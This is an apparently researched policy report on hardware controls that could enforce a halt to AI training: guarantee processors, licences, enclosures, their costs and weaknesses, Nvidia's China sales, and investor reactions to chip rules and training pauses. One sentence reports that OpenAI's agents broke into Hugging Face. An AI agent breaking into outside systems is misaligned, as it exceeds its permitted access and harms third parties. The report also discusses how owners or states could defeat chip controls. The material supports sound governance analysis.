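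In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor. The developer declares each calculation, and the processor repeats a random sample to check the declarations. It then signs a certificate that the work complied, without revealing the model.

Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to match one of the 192 main computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip, which would let it repeat about 0.5% of the work. It would usually miss a single false declaration, but it could expose sustained cheating. If a developer misdeclared 1,000 separate calculations and the processor chose its sample at random, the chance of missing all of them would, by a rough calculation, be (1 − 1/192)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.5%.

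The enclosure around a chip could either show signs of tampering or respond to it by permanently disabling the chip. Visible signs may be enough where inspectors visit regularly. To enforce a halt on an owner willing to break the rules openly, the enclosure would need to disable the chip before the owner could remove the control. Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025 that only four devices on sale held the highest US security rating for such enclosures. They thought a state could probably defeat even the best. An AI chip is also hard to seal because it can give off 1,200 watts of heat.

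| Mechanism | Use in a halt | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Metering on the chip | Shows when a training run passes a limit | Requires R&D |
| Operating licences | Chips stop when the authority withholds renewal | Requires R&D, or near-term if built on existing commercial security features |
| Link limits in the chip | Keep groups too small for large training runs | Speculative |
| Link limits in other data-centre equipment | The same, but easier for the owner to undo | Near-term |
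| FlexHEG | Checks and enforces rules set by agreement | Requires R&D |

### Design and parts

Research is the smallest cost. Petrie and Aarne think an outside team with $10–100 million could develop a FlexHEG that works with leading chips. Their plan has four projects, covering the enclosure, the guarantee processor, the record of calculations and the automatic checking of rules. Together, these would take an estimated 52 to roughly 92 person-years, or $26–46 million at an assumed $500,000 per person-year. That excludes the cost of combining the parts and hiring specialists to attack them. Even $100 million would be only $10 per chip if spread across 10 million chips.

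The price of the parts is much less certain. For metering, Ansari cites a design in which 10,000 security blocks, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, would occupy less than 1% of an H100. On the assumption that the chip's silicon costs $300 to make, the blocks would account for less than $3. But Ansari doubts that blocks this small could also hold the protections they would need against physical attack, and does not assess the wider economic costs. O'Gara and colleagues list cost among the questions that still need research.

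A FlexHEG would cost more, since it needs a second processor, an enclosure, sensors and perhaps a battery. Petrie and Aarne guess that buyers would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in normal circumstances, 5% if regulation required it, and 20% with high-level support. On a $37,500 chip, those increases would be $375–750, $1,875 and $7,500. Designers can use these figures as targets, but they are not evidence that a FlexHEG could be built within them.

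Several chips could share an enclosure, which would spread its cost. But opening the enclosure to replace a failed chip would weaken its security, so the operator might have to seal spares inside. Three spares for every 72 working chips would add about $1,560 to the cost of each working chip, so the chips' reliability could affect the final price more than the enclosure does.

### Lost performance

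If the control costs $500 per chip, putting it on 10 million chips would cost $5 billion. It might also slow each chip. Nvidia reported $89 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter that ended in July 2026, or $356 billion a year at that rate, so a 1% slowdown would waste about $3.6 billion of what customers bought each year. These are rough calculations, and neither the $500 nor the 1% comes from a working product.

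The two sums are comparable because $356 billion would buy 10 million chips at $35,600 each, so each covers about a year's output. Nvidia's revenue includes networking equipment, but slower chips would leave some of that idle too. The slowdown costs more than the part when

ℓ > c / P

where ℓ is the share of performance lost, c the cost of the part and P the price of the chip. With a $500 part and a $35,600 chip, the dividing line is 1.4%. It falls to 0.3% if the part costs $100 and rises to 5.6% if it costs $2,000. The number of chips makes no difference, because it multiplies both costs equally.

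Counting power and buildings makes a slowdown more expensive relative to the $500 part. If every dollar spent on chips requires another dollar for electricity, cooling and construction (an assumed ratio), a 1% slowdown wastes about $7.1 billion, and the threshold above which a slowdown costs more than the part falls to 0.7%. A control costs less if it uses computing capacity that would otherwise sit idle.

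Encryption is the clearest source of lost performance. Petrie and Aarne estimate how much of an H100's capacity it would take:

share of capacity = bytes sent per second × operations per byte ÷ operations per second

One estimate assumes that encrypting and authenticating a byte takes about 75 operations and that an H100 can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second. The fast links between neighbouring chips can carry 900 × 10⁹ bytes a second, so securing that traffic would take about 3% of the chip's operations (900 × 10⁹ × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵)).

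| What the chip encrypts | Estimated share of capacity | Cost per $35,600 chip | Cost for a year's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic to the wider network | 0.5% | $180 | $1.8 billion |
| Traffic between neighbouring chips | 3% | $1,070 | $10.7 billion |
| All traffic to and from memory | 11% | $3,900 | $39 billion |

The percentages in the table are order-of-magnitude estimates, not measurements, and the dollar figures are rough calculations from them. The percentages probably overstate the slowdown, because they assume constant traffic at the maximum rate and no dedicated encryption circuits. Adding such circuits to AI chips, as storage drives and network cards already do, would recover much of the lost performance but increase the cost of parts.

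The H100 can already encrypt traffic for "confidential computing", which hides data from whoever controls the host machine. Petrie and Aarne report that this encryption adds delay. In April 2025 Nvidia offered only an early version, limited to a single machine. The slowdown on one machine would be a poor predictor of the slowdown in a training run across thousands of chips, where much of the traffic travels between machines.

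### Chips already sold

Owners could add some controls to the chips they already have. A firmware update would be the cheapest because it needs no new parts, but the chipmaker would have to write or at least sign it. Software that records what a chip runs would be quicker to add, but the owner could run something else instead. Neither protects well against an owner with a good laboratory.

For stronger control, Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing the network card that connects each machine to the rest of the cluster. Data for a large training run has to pass through this card, and a company other than the chipmaker could build the replacement. But big cloud companies have their own network hardware, which would be costly to replace. An add-on card is also easier to detach than circuits inside the chip, so it would still need an enclosure.

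Fitting a $500 part to each of the 20 million existing chips assumed earlier for inspections would cost $10 billion. Taking each chip out of use for a day, at $2 an hour, would add $48 per chip, or nearly $1 billion in total, plus technicians' wages. If four chips could share each part, the parts would cost $2.5 billion.

Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in under two years, then retrofit it to existing hardware. Petrie and Aarne estimate that deployment would take two to four years, and only if the parts fit easily into current machines.

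### Secure manufacture and liability

A control secretly altered at the factory could be worse than none. Ansari points out that even a state would struggle to modify thousands of finished chips one by one, whereas a flaw inserted during design or manufacture could affect an entire production run.

Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the guarantee processor's design so that outsiders can compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. If 1% of the processors had been altered, scanning about 230 would give a 90% chance of finding at least one. At an assumed $50,000 per scan, this would cost $11.5 million per batch. Another option is to fit three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and combine their outputs by vote. That would triple the cost of the processors, and one bad processor might still be able to sabotage the chip.

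The cost of a failure depends on whether the control pauses the chip or destroys it. Mistakenly pausing 10 million chips would waste about $480 million a day at $2 per chip-hour, before counting harm to customers who depend on them. If enclosures designed to destroy chips wrongly disabled one in 10,000 each year, owners would lose 1,000 chips worth $37.5 million. A hijacker who triggered all 10 million enclosures would destroy $375 billion of hardware. If the annual probability of that were one in a thousand, the expected loss would be $375 million a year. These failure rates are invented, but the $480 million daily loss from a pause and the $375 billion loss from a hijacking don't depend on them.

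Permanently disabling a chip therefore protects better against tampering but creates a much larger liability. A chipmaker would probably want a government to bear that liability, at least if the law had required the company to install the control. Leaving it with the chips' owners would put the risk on people who had no say in the design.

### Lead times and the price of waiting

New chips will take years to replace old ones. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chipmakers would need one to four years to put the controls into all leading designs. The previous generation would then remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, according to an estimate from Epoch AI, a research institute. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the time a chipmaker starts work.

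The rate at which the industry grows decides much of this. If every new chip has the control, and total computing power doubles every D months, the share without it after t months is

old share = 2^(−t/D)

Epoch AI has estimated that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. At that rate, controlled chips would make up half of all computing power ten months after they began shipping, and 90% after 33 months. If growth slowed to a doubling every two years, reaching 90% would take more than six and a half years. These calculations ignore the retirement of older chips, which would shorten the times slightly.

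If a chipmaker began work on the controls in January 2027, chips with them would displace chips without them at the frontier sometime between about September 2030 and late 2034. Ansari estimates that it could become too late to require such controls between roughly 2032 and 2036, as chip production spreads to more countries and developers get better at training across scattered machines. On the slower schedules, controlled chips might not become standard at the frontier in time.

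Older chips would also remain dangerous after they became a small share of the total. Twenty million H100-class chips would be a small part of a stock that had grown tenfold, but any 10,000 of them could still perform about 10²⁶ operations in a year. A halt that covered only the newest chips would leave enough older ones for about 2,000 runs of that size at once. Governments would have to retrofit the old chips, inspect them or take them out of service.

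At $37,500 a chip, Nvidia's data-centre revenue is equivalent to about 2.4 million chips a quarter. Each quarter of delay adds that many chips without the control, and retrofitting them later would cost $1.3 billion, at $548 each including the cost of a day offline. The extra cost of waiting is smaller, because fitting the part at the factory would also have cost something, but it is still likely to exceed the entire research budget within a few months.

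This is a strong argument for paying for research early, but a weaker one for installing the first version that works. Hardware is hard to change after a sale, and a rushed design could leave millions of chips with the same flaw. Research shortens the delay if governments later decide they need the controls. If they never do, the $100 million would be wasted, but it is less than a third of a per cent of the value of one quarter's chips at Nvidia's selling prices.

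### Foster's plan for licensed chips

Foster's planned bill on operating licences would bring some of these controls into US law. According to Infobae, he announced in November 2026 that he would introduce it in 2027. The bill would require each advanced chip to check its licence before connecting.

Before he helped introduce the Chip Security Act, Foster told Reuters that he wanted regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for preventing chips without a proper export licence from starting up. The Act covered only tracking, so the new bill would return to the second proposal.

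Whether Foster's proposal would help with a halt depends on details he has yet to settle in public. A check made only when a chip connects would not stop a chip that is already running, so the licences would also need to expire. A bill limited to exports would not cover the American data centres where much frontier training takes place. The proposal could cost as little as a firmware update or as much as about $5 billion a year, as in the example above.

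### The objection that a stop function is a security hole

Nvidia's objection to kill switches is stronger against these controls than against location checks, because these controls could stop a chip from working. Anyone who stole the licensing keys or found a flaw in the control might be able to shut down data centres that hospitals and banks rely on. Foreign customers would also have to trust whoever held the keys. Fortune (2025) reported that Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in 2025 over claims that it could track and remotely disable its chips.

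The FlexHEG proposal replies that a control need not be secret or belong to one government. Outsiders could examine its published design, and a small, simple processor is easier to check than a whole AI chip. Several parties would have to sign any change to the rules. The device could issue its certificates to the owner, who would decide whether to share them. Licences could arrive over one-way links, which would give data no path out.

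These measures would make hidden surveillance or a shutdown by one country much harder. They can't rule out an honest mistake in the design, and any system that can enforce a halt must allow someone to stop the chips. Ansari regards the dispute over who holds that power as political and doubts that better engineering can settle it. Petrie and Aarne consider guaranteeing owners a minimum level of performance that no later update could remove. That would limit the damage from abuse, but a generous minimum would also let developers keep training through a halt. No one could patch a flaw in the guaranteed version without the owners' help.

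The same hardware could also make data centres more secure. Encrypted links would protect a model's weights from thieves who tapped the network, and Petrie and Aarne expect companies to develop tamper resistance commercially for that purpose. If AI developers were already paying for enclosures and encryption to protect their models, the extra cost of being able to halt AI development would mainly be the licensing system and the checks on its rules.

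## Nvidia's H20 in China: sales lost to controls and to suspicion

Chipmakers say that foreign customers would stop buying chips that a government could track or switch off. The best evidence comes from the H20, a chip that Nvidia weakened for China to comply with US export rules. The US government stopped its sale in April 2025. By the time sales became legal again that summer, Chinese officials were asking whether the chip contained hidden controls. The ban cost Nvidia roughly $10.5 billion in sales over two quarters. Suspicion of hidden controls cost it between nothing and $5 billion in the following quarter, and the evidence doesn't support a closer estimate.

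### What the ban cost

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export H20s to China. Nvidia (2025) reported that in the quarter that ended on 27 April it sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the rule and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use. It expected to lose a further $8 billion in sales the following quarter, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *NVIDIA Corporation Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call*.

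Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told investors that the rule gave the company no grace period to sell its stock and that the H20 had no market outside China, according to a transcript from VectorShift. Matthew Bryson, an analyst at Wedbush Securities, told Fortune (2025) in June that any customer free to choose would buy a better chip, and that selling H20s at a deep discount would take sales from Nvidia's better products. Nvidia had first expected a charge of $5.5 billion, but it saved about $1 billion by reusing materials. It later sold some of the stock outside China after all, for a benefit of $180 million, Fortune (2025) reported in August.

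Adding the charge to the $10.5 billion in lost sales would count part of the loss twice, because Nvidia would have paid for the chips even if the sales had gone ahead. The ban reduced its profit by about $10.5 billion if it had already committed all the money needed to make the chips, and by less if it could still cancel some of that spending. Nvidia's revenue for the two quarters was $90.8 billion, so the ban removed roughly a tenth of what it would otherwise have sold. Normal demand may have been lower than the lost sales suggest, since Chinese companies had placed large orders before April.

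Much of the $4.5 billion charge arose because the rule came suddenly. With a few months' notice, Nvidia could have sold its inventory and ordered fewer parts, but its Chinese customers could also have stockpiled chips in that time. A government ordering a halt would likewise have to choose whether to give notice.

### The reopening and the backdoor inquiry

In August 2025 the US government began granting licences for H20 sales to some Chinese customers. Nvidia told investors that it might ship $2–5 billion of H20s in the quarter to October if "geopolitical" issues were resolved. It sold about $50 million worth, according to VectorShift's summary of the results.

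By then Congress was considering the bill to track exported chips, and Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over claims that it could track its chips and disable them remotely. Fortune (2025) linked the regulators' questions to American discussion of putting back doors and kill switches in chips to stop smuggling. Nvidia denied that its products contained any. Nvidia reportedly stopped making the H20 after the Chinese government banned the chip on security grounds (Observer, *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates*, 2025).

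In a quarterly filing a year later, Nvidia (2026) blamed the bills. It wrote that after US legislators proposed mandatory features in its chips, China's government publicly questioned whether the H20 had built-in vulnerabilities, "discouraging customers from purchasing our products". No such bill had become law, so if Nvidia is right, this was an anticipation effect, in which an expected rule changes behaviour before it applies. Chipmakers could therefore start losing sales as soon as legislators propose a capacity to halt AI.

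Nvidia has legal reasons not to lie in a filing, but the passage gives no amount and comes from a section where companies list everything that might hurt them. Nvidia also had an interest in blaming a bill that it had declined to endorse. In November 2025, Kress told investors that the missing orders were due to "geopolitical issues and the increasingly competitive market in China", according to Motley Fool (2025). The geopolitical issues could include the backdoor inquiry, but the competitive market refers to Chinese rivals.

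### The H200, from licence to halt

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has roughly twice the H20's performance, according to an estimate in The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says he checks out Nvidia memes*. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had been arguing to reporters that China would not accept degraded chips, according to AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans as Debate over Intensifying AI Race* (2025). Another possible reason for the H20's failure, then, is that buyers thought it too weak.

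BIS replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review in January 2026. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), Chinese buyers had to follow screening procedures, independent testers in the US had to check the chips, and shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers. The chips were also subject to a 25% tariff because they entered the US for testing.

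Nvidia said in its filing that it had been unable to pass any of this tariff on to customers. By a rough calculation, the tariff on $2.4 billion of sales would be as much as $600 million if customs valued the chips at their selling price. Nvidia's shareholders bore the cost because Chinese buyers had domestic alternatives and a government that discouraged imports.

The first licences came in February, but in May Beijing had still not formally approved imports, according to MLex (2026). Nvidia took a $0.4 billion charge on H200 inventory and commitments in the half-year to July. Licensed shipments brought in less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to July.

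Sales then picked up. In the quarter to 25 October 2026 Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. This was about 2% of its total revenue of $115.8 billion (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*). On 17 November Kress, who was briefly running the company, announced that the shipments had stopped.

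She gave no reason. In CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*, Dilin Wu, a strategist at the broker Pepperstone, said Nvidia seemed to be trying to reassure regulators about compliance. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET pointed instead to China, which he said had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped shipping, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

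Reuters reported in *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, published by The Standard, that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. At an assumed $25,000 each, they would be worth $15 billion, more than the sales Nvidia lost to the H20 ban. But a stock of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's August filing, in which the company described the licensed quantities as small. Its licensed sales in the two quarters to October were less than $3.3 billion, or $5,500 for each of the 600,000 chips, so it can't have counted most of them as sales under those licences.

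By early December Nvidia had told investors to expect no revenue from China. Eastland reports that the AI Overwatch Act, one of the chip bills attached to the defence package, would keep Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell-class chips out of the country for at least another 18 months.

### How much of the loss suspicion explains

To sell the H20 in China, Nvidia needs a US licence, permission from Beijing and a willing buyer. When any of these is missing, sales figures can't show whether the others are present. Nvidia had no licence from April to August 2025, so its losses in those months are attributable to the US ban. Cotton's tracking bill can't have caused the April charge, because he introduced it in May.

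Once the licences came, Beijing's restrictions became the main obstacle. Nvidia sold $50 million of H20s when it had thought $2–5 billion possible, a shortfall of $1.95–4.95 billion. If Nvidia's forecast was sound, suspicion could have cost it at most $4.95 billion in sales that quarter, and that much only if suspicion was the sole reason for the restrictions, which it clearly wasn't.

| Period | Loss | Kind of figure | Cause |
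|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter to April 2025 | $4.5 billion charge on the H20 | Measured, in Nvidia's accounts | US ban |
| Quarter to April 2025 | $2.5 billion of H20s not shipped | Nvidia's own estimate | US ban |
| Quarter to July 2025 | $8 billion of H20 sales | Nvidia's forecast | US ban |
| Quarter to October 2025 | $1.95–4.95 billion of H20 sales | Rough calculation from Nvidia's forecast | Chinese restrictions, due to a mix of domestic-chip policy and suspicion |
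| Late January to July 2026 | $0.4 billion charge on the H200 | Measured, in Nvidia's accounts | Probably Chinese restrictions |
| From November 2026 | About $2.4 billion a quarter | Rough calculation, if sales had stayed level | Nvidia's decision to stop, reason unknown |

Beijing's policy of buying domestic chips probably explains most of the shortfall. Nvidia says the Chinese government has encouraged customers to buy from Nvidia's Chinese competitors and has proposed efficiency standards for data-centre chips that could keep Nvidia out. Reuters reported that China restricted the H200 to reduce its dependence on American technology. In September 2025, China's antitrust regulator issued a preliminary finding that Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by selling them degraded products. A government worried mainly about backdoors would have little reason to complain that Nvidia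 was withholding its better chips, although different agencies may have had different worries.

Chinese companies seem to have been less suspicious than their government. When Beijing allowed some Hopper chips into the country in 2026, companies bought $2.4 billion worth in a quarter, even though American inspectors had handled the chips. Several large internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each. Chinese firms also used Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. When the US moved to cut off that access with a new rule in November, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

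This evidence makes it hard to argue that customers stopped buying on their own initiative. It is less informative about the government's motives. Security fears and industrial policy led to the same instruction to the same companies, and officials who wanted to favour Chinese chips would have found talk of American kill switches useful whether or not they believed it. If the US had never discussed such controls, Beijing might have discouraged purchases of the H20 anyway, perhaps somewhat later or less firmly.

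If suspicion explained 0.6% of the smallest shortfall in the range, it would have cost Nvidia $12 million in sales in one quarter, as much as CBO's estimate for the Chip Security Act. Nvidia had $57 billion in revenue that quarter, so suspicion would have to explain a much larger share of the shortfall to matter to the company.

Lost Chinese sales also cost Nvidia less while it can sell everything it makes. In November 2025 it said its cloud customers were sold out and supply was constrained, so it could sell new production to other buyers, though not the H20s it had already made. Jefferies, an investment bank, estimated that the November 2026 rule on foreign data centres might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion the next year, while Kress said a backlog of orders would prevent any effect on total revenue. She had good reason to calm investors, but the shortage is real enough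 that a gross estimate like Jefferies' is a poor guide to the net loss. Each lost customer will cost Nvidia more if supply catches up with demand.

### Whether tracking would close markets or open them

Nvidia argues that mandatory controls would cost it sales well beyond China. In its August 2026 filing, it warned that tracking and throttling features could create security holes, expose it to liability and reduce demand. According to Transformer, Nvidia treats backdoors and tracking as one problem because either could lose it the trust of overseas customers. Huang has put the Chinese market alone at $50 billion a year, but that figure is a poor measure of what tracking might cost because it includes sales of better chips that Washington would not license anyway.

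CAIS Action Fund and IAPS both reply that tracking could open markets by reducing the need for blanket restrictions. CAIS Action Fund adds that blocking sales to every region where smuggling is common pushes countries there towards Chinese suppliers.

The H200 gives this reply some support. Washington reopened a market on condition that testers and buyers carried out certain checks, and Nvidia made $2.4 billion there in a quarter. But those checks covered the chips' performance and security and the buyers' identity more than the chips' location, and the reopening followed a presidential summit and months of lobbying by Huang. The November rule then tightened access to American chips in foreign data centres, so chipmakers are right not to count on extra sales.

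Effective tracking would also end sales that depend on smuggling. CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips, worth $5–7 billion, to China in 2024. Nvidia earned money when it first sold those chips, so effective tracking could reduce its revenue even if every legitimate customer fully trusted the company. An estimate of sales lost to distrust would have to exclude the smuggled chips.

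Buyers in the Gulf, India and Southeast Asia would provide better evidence than China, because their governments have less reason to favour a domestic rival. None appears to have said publicly that it would refuse or welcome tracked chips. Their silence may not mean much, since a company waiting for scarce chips gains little by criticising its supplier.

Nvidia claims in the filing that export controls have already hurt demand in Southeast Asia and led customers in the Middle East to look at suppliers in China, Europe and Israel. It gives no figures and mainly blames the licensing process and the fear of future restrictions. Exports of its best chips to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam have needed licences since 2023, so a buyer there might reasonably accept a location check in return for a faster licence.

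In 2025 Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of chip diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that Nvidia had deployed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling, according to Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026). Nvidia is requiring foreign neoclouds to use the software and will also inspect chips at customers' sites, but it hasn't announced any penalties for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

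The software covered just over 100,000 data-centre chips at that point. At $37,500 a chip, that is roughly 3.5% of one quarter's sales. Until November most customers could choose whether to install it, so the low number may reflect indifference as much as distrust.

Nvidia designed its monitoring software to calm fears of hidden controls. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, reports that customers install and manage it themselves, that outsiders can audit its code, and that it can't disable a chip. If foreign neoclouds accept it, that will show they tolerate being tracked. Under operating licences, they would also have to accept that an outside authority could stop their chips. Chinese officials suspected that the H20 could be stopped this way, but Nvidia denied having that power.

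## How investors responded to pauses and restrictions in 2025 and 2026

A standing ability to halt AI could lead investors to charge more to finance data centres. The industry borrows heavily, so even a small increase could cost more than all the registers and inspectors. Share prices from 2025 and 2026 can't show whether investors would do this, because too much other news moved them. Bonds are better evidence, and in late 2026 investors demanded much higher returns from data-centre developers. Some cited expected regulation, but the increases fit doubts about weak borrowers better than fear of a halt.

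### How a possible halt raises the return investors need

Suppose a halt has probability h in any year and would destroy a share L of an asset's value. If r is the return investors would accept without that risk, the return y that they need in the years without a halt is given by

(1 + y)(1 − hL) = 1 + r, or roughly y = r + hL

With h at 1% and L at 90%, capital costs about 0.9 percentage points more a year.

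Halt-readiness infrastructure could change both the probability of a halt (h) and the loss it would cause (L). A government without it might respond to an emergency by cutting the power or seizing the chips. A government with registers and inspectors could stop the dangerous training runs for a fixed time and leave other work alone. It might also order a halt more readily, because halting would be easier. If h rose to 2% but L fell to 40%, the extra return would be 0.8 points, a tenth of a point less than before. For the four largest cloud companies, that difference is worth the $730 million a year calculated earlier. But if h rose to 3%, the extra return would be 1.2 points, and readiness would make capital more expensive. These inputs are all invented. Readiness makes capital cheaper only if it cuts the loss by a larger factor than it raises the probability.

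A chip owner's loss depends mostly on how long a halt lasts and what it covers. If a chip has a useful life of five years, a two-year halt wastes about 40% of that life and a six-month halt about 10%. An owner who could keep using the chips to answer customers' questions would lose less. A halt that also stopped the production of new chips might raise the value of existing ones.

The formula h × L gives only the average loss. Investors would probably also want a risk premium, because AI companies make up so much of the stock market that a halt would hurt most investors at once, and they couldn't avoid it by diversifying.

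### Why uncertainty can delay construction

Uncertainty about a future rule can also make companies postpone investment. The standard account, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), treats the opportunity to invest in an irreversible project as an option. A company that builds now gives up the chance to wait for more information.

Suppose a data centre costs $100 million. It will be worth $140 million if the government leaves it alone and $70 million if a strict law passes, with even odds, and the company will know which in a year. Building now earns an average of $105 million − $100 million = $5 million. A company that waits can build only if the news is good. At a discount rate of 10%, waiting is worth

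0.5 × ($140 million − $100 million) / 1.1 = $18 million

so the company should wait, even though the project is profitable today. That changes if waiting lets a rival take its customers. If a year's delay cut the value in the good case to $110 million, waiting would be worth only $4.5 million and the company should build at once. AI developers mostly seem to believe they are in this position.

Evidence from other industries supports the theory that policy uncertainty reduces investment. Brandon Julio and Youngsuk Yook, in *Political Uncertainty and Corporate Investment Cycles* (2012), studied national elections in 48 countries and found that companies invested 4.8% less on average in election years. Elections are a good test because most are scheduled in advance, so a fall in investment is unlikely to have caused them. Huseyin Gulen and Mihai Ion, in *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment*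 (2016), used an index of policy uncertainty based on newspaper articles and found that investment fell most at companies whose spending was hardest to reverse. Data centres probably belong in that group. A 4.8% cut in the four cloud companies' plans would postpone about $35 billion of spending a year, though there is no evidence that AI companies would react like the average firm.

This theory gives governments a reason to set the rules early. A law that specifies who can order a halt, for how long and on what evidence might disrupt investment less than years of argument over whether to pass one.

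### What a share price can reveal

An event study measures how far a share moved on the day of some news, beyond what the rest of the market would lead one to expect:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual daily drift and β is how strongly it normally moves with the market. A researcher estimates both from data for earlier months.

The method works when the news is a surprise and nothing else moves the price that day. If investors already thought a law had a 50% chance of passing and the news raised it to 75%, the price change would reflect only a quarter of the law's full effect. A fall in price also doesn't show whether investors expect lower profits or want a higher return for the risk, because either would cause it.

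Small effects on share prices are hard to detect. A common shortcut values a company at D/(r − g), where D is next year's payout to shareholders, r is the return they require and g is the growth rate of the payout. If r − g is 4%, raising r by a tenth of a percentage point lowers the value by 2.4%. For Nvidia, which was worth $4.01 trillion at the close on 12 November 2026 according to Jagran Josh's *NVIDIA Stock Crash* (2026), that is about $98 billion. Its shares moved by more than 2.4% on each of the four trading days up to that date. An event study could therefore miss a loss of that size, which is thousands of times larger than the $12 million that CBO expects the Chip Security Act to cost.

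### The chip rules of 2025

On 13 January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration released the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped the number of advanced chips that most countries could buy. Nvidia's shares fell about 2% that day, while the Nasdaq fell about 0.4%. Reports about the rule had appeared the week before, so some investors had probably already reacted. Two weeks later, a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek set off a 17% fall in Nvidia's shares in one day.

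Within a month of the rule, Meta announced plans to invest up to $65 billion in 2025, Alphabet about $75 billion and Amazon about $100 billion, all far more than in 2024. These plans are weak evidence of how investors respond to the threat of a halt, because the rule mainly restricted foreign buyers and might have helped American cloud companies. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

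The April controls on the H20 were a clearer surprise. Nvidia disclosed them after trading closed on 15 April, along with the accounting charge described in the previous section, and its shares fell about 7% the next day. The Nasdaq fell about 3%, partly because of worries over tariffs. Subtracting the Nasdaq's fall from Nvidia's leaves 4%, or roughly $110 billion of Nvidia's value at the time. But if Nvidia normally moves 1.7% for every 1% move in the index (an assumed figure), the fall not explained by the index is only about 2%, or $50 billion.

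Both estimates are well above the $10.5 billion in sales that Nvidia lost over two quarters, so investors presumably expected the losses to continue. Nvidia's sales in China were about $17 billion in its 2025 financial year, according to SalkunRakentaja's *Sirujätti Nvidian markkina-arvosta pyyhkiytyi hetkessä lähes 460 miljardia dollaria* (2025). The estimated fall of $50–110 billion equals three to six years of those sales. Lost customers could explain the fall even if investors did not require a higher return.

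Lenders and builders carried on after the chip controls. Two weeks later, Meta raised the upper end of its 2025 investment plan to $72 billion. In May 2025 CoreWeave, a cloud company that depends on Nvidia's chips, sought to sell $1.5 billion of bonds and sold $2 billion, at an interest rate of 9.25%. In June 2026, after another year of arguments over chip controls, it paid 9.675%, only about 0.4 percentage points more.

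In November 2025 the administration also blocked the B30A, another chip that Nvidia had weakened for China. SalkunRakentaja reports that Nvidia lost about $455 billion of its value in four days, or 27 times its yearly Chinese sales. The block can't account for most of that loss. The fall began on Tuesday, two days before the administration told federal agencies of its decision. In the same week Beijing ordered state-funded data centres to use Chinese chips, and OpenAI's finance chief alarmed investors by suggesting that the company might seek federal guarantees for its spending. Shares in AMD and Broadcom also fell.

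### The training pauses and the White House accord

The voluntary pauses of 2026 were closer to a halt. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 31 August Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September OpenAI announced a wider pause affecting its most capable models. Neither company was publicly traded at the time, so the only evidence of how investors reacted is the valuations discussed in funding rounds and in the press.

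On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model over safety concerns. The next day Bloomberg reported that the company was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. OpenAI evidently didn't think the pause had ruined its prospects. But the talks must have begun before the report on the model, and investors had not agreed to the valuation OpenAI hoped for.

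OpenAI's later revenue shortfall had a different reported cause. The company ended November with annualised revenue of $50 billion, about 20% below its internal target, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in NDTV Profit's *Double Whammy?* (2026). The report attributed the shortfall mostly to the slow debut of a newer model, GPT-6.2.

Anthropic's experience is just as ambiguous. It raised $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation, then said in June that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier AI development, according to Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*. Reported valuations still rose to $2 trillion by mid-August. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that they had dropped to roughly $1.5 trillion by late October and attributes the drop to slower growth and falling prices for AI. Revenue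 grew 145% in the second quarter but only 45% in the third.

The training pause fell between those two valuations and may have contributed to the difference. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. A pause of a few weeks would delay the next model slightly, but a halt of six months or more would leave the company selling models that are usually out of date by that age. L could therefore be much higher for a developer than for the owner of the building it rents.

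A company's shareholders might lose less from a halt that applied to everyone than from an equally long pause by their company alone, because a general halt would protect its market share. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus for Anthropic's planned stock market listing, thezvi notes that the company won't slow down alone and expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to speed up its own research.

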